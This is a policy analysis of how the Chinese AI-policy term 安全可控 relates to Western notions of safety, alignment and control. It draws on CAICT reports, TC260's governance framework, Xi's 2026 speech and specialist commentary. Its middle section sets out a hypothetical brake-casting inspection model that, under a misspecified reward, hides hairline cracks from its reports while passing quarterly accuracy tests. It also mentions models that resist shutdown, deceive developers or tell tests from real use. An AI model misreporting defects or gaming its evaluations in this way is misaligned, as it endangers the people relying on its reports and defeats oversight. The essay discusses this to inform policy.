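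The report's most useful example for an industrial plant comes from coal mining. In some automated mines, the AI system that directs operations must report a confidence level for each decision and the factors that influenced it. A separate set of safety rules, written by experts, then checks the decision. A steelworks could do the same with its furnace, rejecting any recommended temperature outside a safe range. CAICT describes the result as both intelligent and "controllable" (可控), a term that does not refer here to where the chips came from.

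### Promises and obligations

Chinese AI companies have also made voluntary safety promises. CAICT drafted the first set, which the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released in December 2024, and 22 companies had signed by the time of the 2026 report. In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, published an extended version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The framework does not use 安全可控, and its official English text often uses "security and safety" for 安全.

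Companies promise to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set limits on risk, and have specialists attack their models to find weaknesses before each release or update. They also promise to protect training data and users' information, test their infrastructure for security holes, and tell the public about their models' abilities, limitations and risks. The 2024 version of these commitments already included research on frontier safety. The 2025 version added international cooperation and a promise to guard against frontier risks.

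In the last promise, companies undertake only to study how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in high-risk situations. The text does not mention models that resist shutdown or deceive their developers, although CAICT discussed both six months later. Each company sets its own limits, and the text does not specify a level of danger at which a company must stop developing or releasing a model.

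The framework has no penalties, and checking has mostly relied on companies' own disclosures. In July 2025, 18 of the companies published 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organise their safety teams and test their models. CAICT said at the time that it would promote the framework through further disclosure and testing. In January 2026 it was still recommending tests to verify companies' disclosures, which suggests that nobody was yet checking them routinely.

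Some duties on AI behaviour are compulsory, but they come mainly from rules that the cyberspace regulator administers. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, which MIIT co-signed, providers of services to the public that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2024, according to CAICT, 252 generative AI products had completed the full filing and another 57 had completed a simpler registration. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only in-house, such as one that runs a furnace at a steelworks. The steelworks would still have to obey workplace safety law and protect its production data, but it could choose whether to follow CAICT's advice on testing the model.

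## How the idea compares with Western AI safety and alignment

In English-language research, "AI safety" means preventing AI systems from causing harm, and "alignment" means getting them to do what people intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms. "Western" is a loose label for its definitions, since China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel and two of the report's senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

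| English term | Meaning for an AI system | Nearest Chinese word |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unlikely to cause harm, through either misuse or malfunction | 安全 |
| Security | Withstands technical interference, such as cyberattacks | 安全 |
| Reliability | Consistently does its intended job in the conditions its designers had in mind | 可靠 |
| Control | People can influence its behaviour, and adjust or halt it | 可控 |
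| Alignment | Tends to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms | 对齐 |
| Loss of control | Operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | 失控 |

None of these definitions covers where a system's parts come from. The Chinese word for alignment, 对齐 (*duiqi*), does not appear in 安全可控 or any of the similar formulas.

Alignment concerns what a system tends to do, while control concerns what people can do about it. A company could keep a misaligned model under control by checking all its work. Loss of control is more likely with a misaligned system, which might hide its actions or resist shutdown, but it can happen in other ways. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" form, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make the decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more broadly that humans can lose control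 without any AI gaining it, and criticizes writers on the subject for often leaving "control" undefined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers more concretely to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

### A factory model that hides defects

A hypothetical case shows how much the Chinese and Western ideas can differ. A Chinese factory makes metal castings for car brakes. An AI model examines photographs of each casting and writes a report, and staff scrap any casting that the model reports as cracked. The factory keeps training the model while it is in use, rewarding it for the number of castings that leave the factory. The managers want more good castings, but the reward counts bad ones too. After a few months, the model has learned to leave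 hairline cracks out of its reports.

The model runs on Chinese chips, so no foreign government can stop the factory from replacing them, and it leaks no data. Engineers test its accuracy every quarter on a standard set of photographs, and it finds nearly all the cracks. Those photographs look different from the ones taken on the production line, and the model was never rewarded for missing cracks in them. It therefore meets all three meanings of 安全可控 as people usually measure them, even though it lets cracked brake parts through.

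Bengio and colleagues call this kind of mistake "goal misspecification", in which the developer or user gives the system a goal that only approximates the one they have in mind. They cite an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The factory model's mistake does not require that ability, since the model has only learned different habits for two kinds of picture, but a model that had it would be much harder to catch.

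A Chinese engineer could fairly object that a model that hides cracks is neither 可靠 (reliable), because it is not doing its job, nor really 可控 (controllable), because staff cannot overrule a decision they do not know about. This is right, so the problem is mostly in the tests rather than the terms. A German factory using the same accuracy test would miss the same cracks. To find them, either factory would have to cut open a random sample of the castings that the model had passed.

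The case is also far less serious than the catastrophes that some AI safety researchers fear, because the managers can switch the model off once they find out. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, divides loss of control into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" forms, and the factory's problem would be a deviation at most.

Now suppose the model reports every crack but runs on American chips, and the US government bans further sales. The model is as well aligned as before, and the castings are just as safe. But the factory cannot replace the chips when they fail, so the system is not 自主可控 ("independently controllable"). It would also do badly on one of the tests in China's 2018 standard, the user's right to choose another product.

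In a third version, the managers know about the cracks and train the model to hide them. The model is aligned with the managers' intentions, and they control it completely, but it is as dangerous to drivers as before. Like 可控, "aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes count. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in their definition, which allows for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A chatbot that follows the Party's line on Taiwan is therefore aligned with its developer and the regulator, whatever its users want.

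### The argument from history, measurement and use

There is a good argument that the word "controllable" in a Chinese policy document does not show concern about alignment. It has three premises:

1. The phrase is older than the concern. When it entered China's banking rules and security law in 2014 and 2015, the worry was foreign suppliers and insecure networks.
2. Officials have measured it by things that reveal nothing about a model's goals, such as who owns the intellectual property and whether the supplier has filed the source code.
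3. Many of the officials who use it and its relatives are responsible for industry or networks. Jin, for example, called for controllable supply chains and said little about how AI behaves.

The history is the weakest of these, because old phrases acquire new meanings. The related formula 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable, controllable") was applied to AI as early as 2018. In October 2023, when Jin had been minister for just over a year, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, in a passage that CAICT quotes, called for improvements in the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technology.

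How a government measures safety and control is better evidence of its concerns, since a government worried about models' goals would be unlikely to check for problems with them by asking who owns the patents. But a government could be concerned about alignment and still have no good test for it. Bengio and colleagues describe alignment as an open scientific problem, and Western governments have no reliable test either.

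The premise about who uses the phrase is true of MIIT but not of the whole Chinese state. The cyberspace regulator and its technical bodies have written much more than MIIT about AI escaping human control.

The argument therefore shows that the word "controllable" in an MIIT document is not enough to conclude that the ministry is worried about misaligned AI. It does not show that China's leaders are unconcerned. Documents that discuss AI behaviour directly are much more useful for judging whether they are.

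### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed of these documents is the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which came out in September 2024, while Jin was still minister. It was written by TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China. The committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

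TC260 also warned that "certain countries" might use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. This warning appears in the chapter on AI's "inherent safety risks", along with biased models and false output. The warning about AI seizing control comes at the end of a separate list of ethical risks in the use of AI. TC260 therefore treated both an American export ban and a machine takeover as matters of AI 安全.

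The committee's remedies were much less dramatic than its warnings. For ethical risks, its technical measures called for filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination, and for equipping AI systems in key sectors with emergency controls. Neither measure would show whether a model had learned the wrong goal.

Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, adds a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix that calls for ultimate human control and "value alignment", according to Jiang's China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, said the new principle was meant to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable"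 and to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

Hong's explanation is strong evidence that "controllable" can now refer to the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. It is less clear how much effect the framework will have. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks. They expect China's binding rules to keep prioritizing control of political content.

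Still, they think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and companies, which makes it better evidence of real concern than a document written for diplomats. The framework may also lead to firmer rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for detailed standards, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0 has five grades, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it. The regulators of each industry are meant to adapt the grades.

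Version 2.0 would only partly help the brake factory. It calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. But an inspector who relies on the model's report will still approve a cracked casting, and nobody will press an emergency button without knowing that something is wrong. The principle of value alignment is more relevant to the problem, but a regulator would have to turn it into a test to apply it. For most factories, the natural regulator is MIIT.

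### Xi's speech in July 2026

Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is the clearest case of a top leader applying the phrase 安全可控 itself to the behaviour of AI. The phrase opens the second of his four proposals, in which he calls AI a "trusted tool" and says it must always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). The term 可控 usually leaves unstated who has control, but here Xi specifies that humans do. Near the end of the speech, he also calls for better measures against "loss of control" (失控).

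Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, commented on the conference in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' responses. She found no earlier case of Xi mentioning loss of control specifically in connection with AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

Arcesati also thought Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) might show concern about flaws in how models are designed. This is weak evidence, because Chinese experts use "inherent" broadly. TC260 counted foreign export bans as an inherent risk in 2024, and CAICT counted poisoned training data as one. Accounts of version 2.0 generally place AI vying with humanity for control among the "derivative" (衍生) risks, the same word that Xi's translator rendered as "secondary". Xi's two adjectives cover almost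 anything that could go wrong with AI, so they do not show which danger he had in mind.

Xi came closest to alignment in a different part of the speech. In his third proposal, on respect between civilisations, he said that people should shape AI's values with "humanity's common values" (全人类共同价值), a stock phrase of his diplomacy. This covers which values AI should have, but not the technical problem of giving a model those values or checking whether it has them. His practical proposals were laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Monitoring could include tests for hidden goals, but he did not go into that much detail.

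### Where the China specialists differ

Arcesati is the most cautious about reading Western concerns into Xi's words. In her view, "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and it is not clear that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. She pointed to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, which suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. She contrasted this with Western debates about superintelligence, but the contrast is only partial, because Bengio and colleagues describe a similar idea, the passive loss of control.

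Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu's explanation is that the dangers of the most advanced models seemed remote to Beijing while Chinese models lagged behind, and seem less remote now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. A country that wants to lead on AI also has to show that it shares other countries' worries. Lu did not claim to know whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, or whether action would follow.

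Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules from Beijing on what Chinese companies may release. But she thought Xi was not ready to give up on open-source AI.

A year before the speech, Singer and Sheehan (2025) proposed a more general theory in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They argue that the Party tightens its control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels weak. Regulators cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, when China seemed to be doing well in AI and its economy could absorb the cost. The release of ChatGPT and an economic slump then led them to relax. Singer and Sheehan date this "Catch-Up Era" from late 2022 to early 2025, which is almost exactly Jin's time as minister. If they are right, Jin's emphasis on growth reflected the circumstances of the period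 at least as much as his own views.

In this theory, "control" mostly means the state's control over companies and information. For example, some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, have reportedly had to hand over their passports, which keeps engineers in the country but does not make their models better aligned.

Lu's explanation and Singer and Sheehan's both predict stricter rules as Chinese AI improves, so the stricter rules that Schaefer expects would not settle which is right. The content of the new tests would be better evidence. If regulators begin to check models for deception or resistance to shutdown, Lu's explanation will look stronger. If they mainly add questions about politically sensitive subjects, a strong focus of the compliance audits that Singer and Sheehan describe, it will look as though regulators have simply returned to their earlier priorities as they became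 more confident. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that a weak economy could keep the rules loose for a while.

The Party may not entirely separate the two kinds of control. Sheehan and Singer suggest that Beijing fears AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, had already found that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, argued that China was using the conference to win over developing countries. Xi's speech is therefore probably a less reliable guide to domestic priorities than version 2.0 of the framework.

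English translations are too inconsistent to settle these disagreements. TC260 calls its document a "Safety" framework in English, but the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, described its subject as the "security governance of AI". An English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) uses both "Cybersecurity" and "Safety" in the full title for the same Chinese word. Singer and Sheehan call an earlier draft "Basic Security Requirements". Chinese specialists can still distinguish safety from security when they need to. In its January 2026 report, CAICT treated AI 安全 as a different problem from network 安全 and data 安全, and a harder one to test for. Western governments have blurred the distinction too. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

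### Western governments and their suppliers

Western governments also want technology that suppliers cannot use against them, although they usually treat this as a matter of national security or supply-chain risk instead of AI safety. Britain's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, closely resembles the Chinese policies. From 2010, engineers at a special centre in Oxfordshire examined Huawei's source code for weaknesses, much as China's banking regulator later wanted to do with foreign products. In July 2020 the British government told telecoms operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, partly because new American sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and British experts doubted that they could vouch for the result. Chinese policy under 安全可控 also often treats supply problems as security problems.

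The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is closer to the question of alignment. It began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

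The Pentagon's complaint was about whether a supplier can shape what a product does after the customer has bought it, which is also one of the concerns behind China's 2018 standard. It was not about dependence on foreigners, since Anthropic is American. A model that keeps to its developer's limits on surveillance may be well aligned with the developer's intentions and, for that reason, hard for the military to control.
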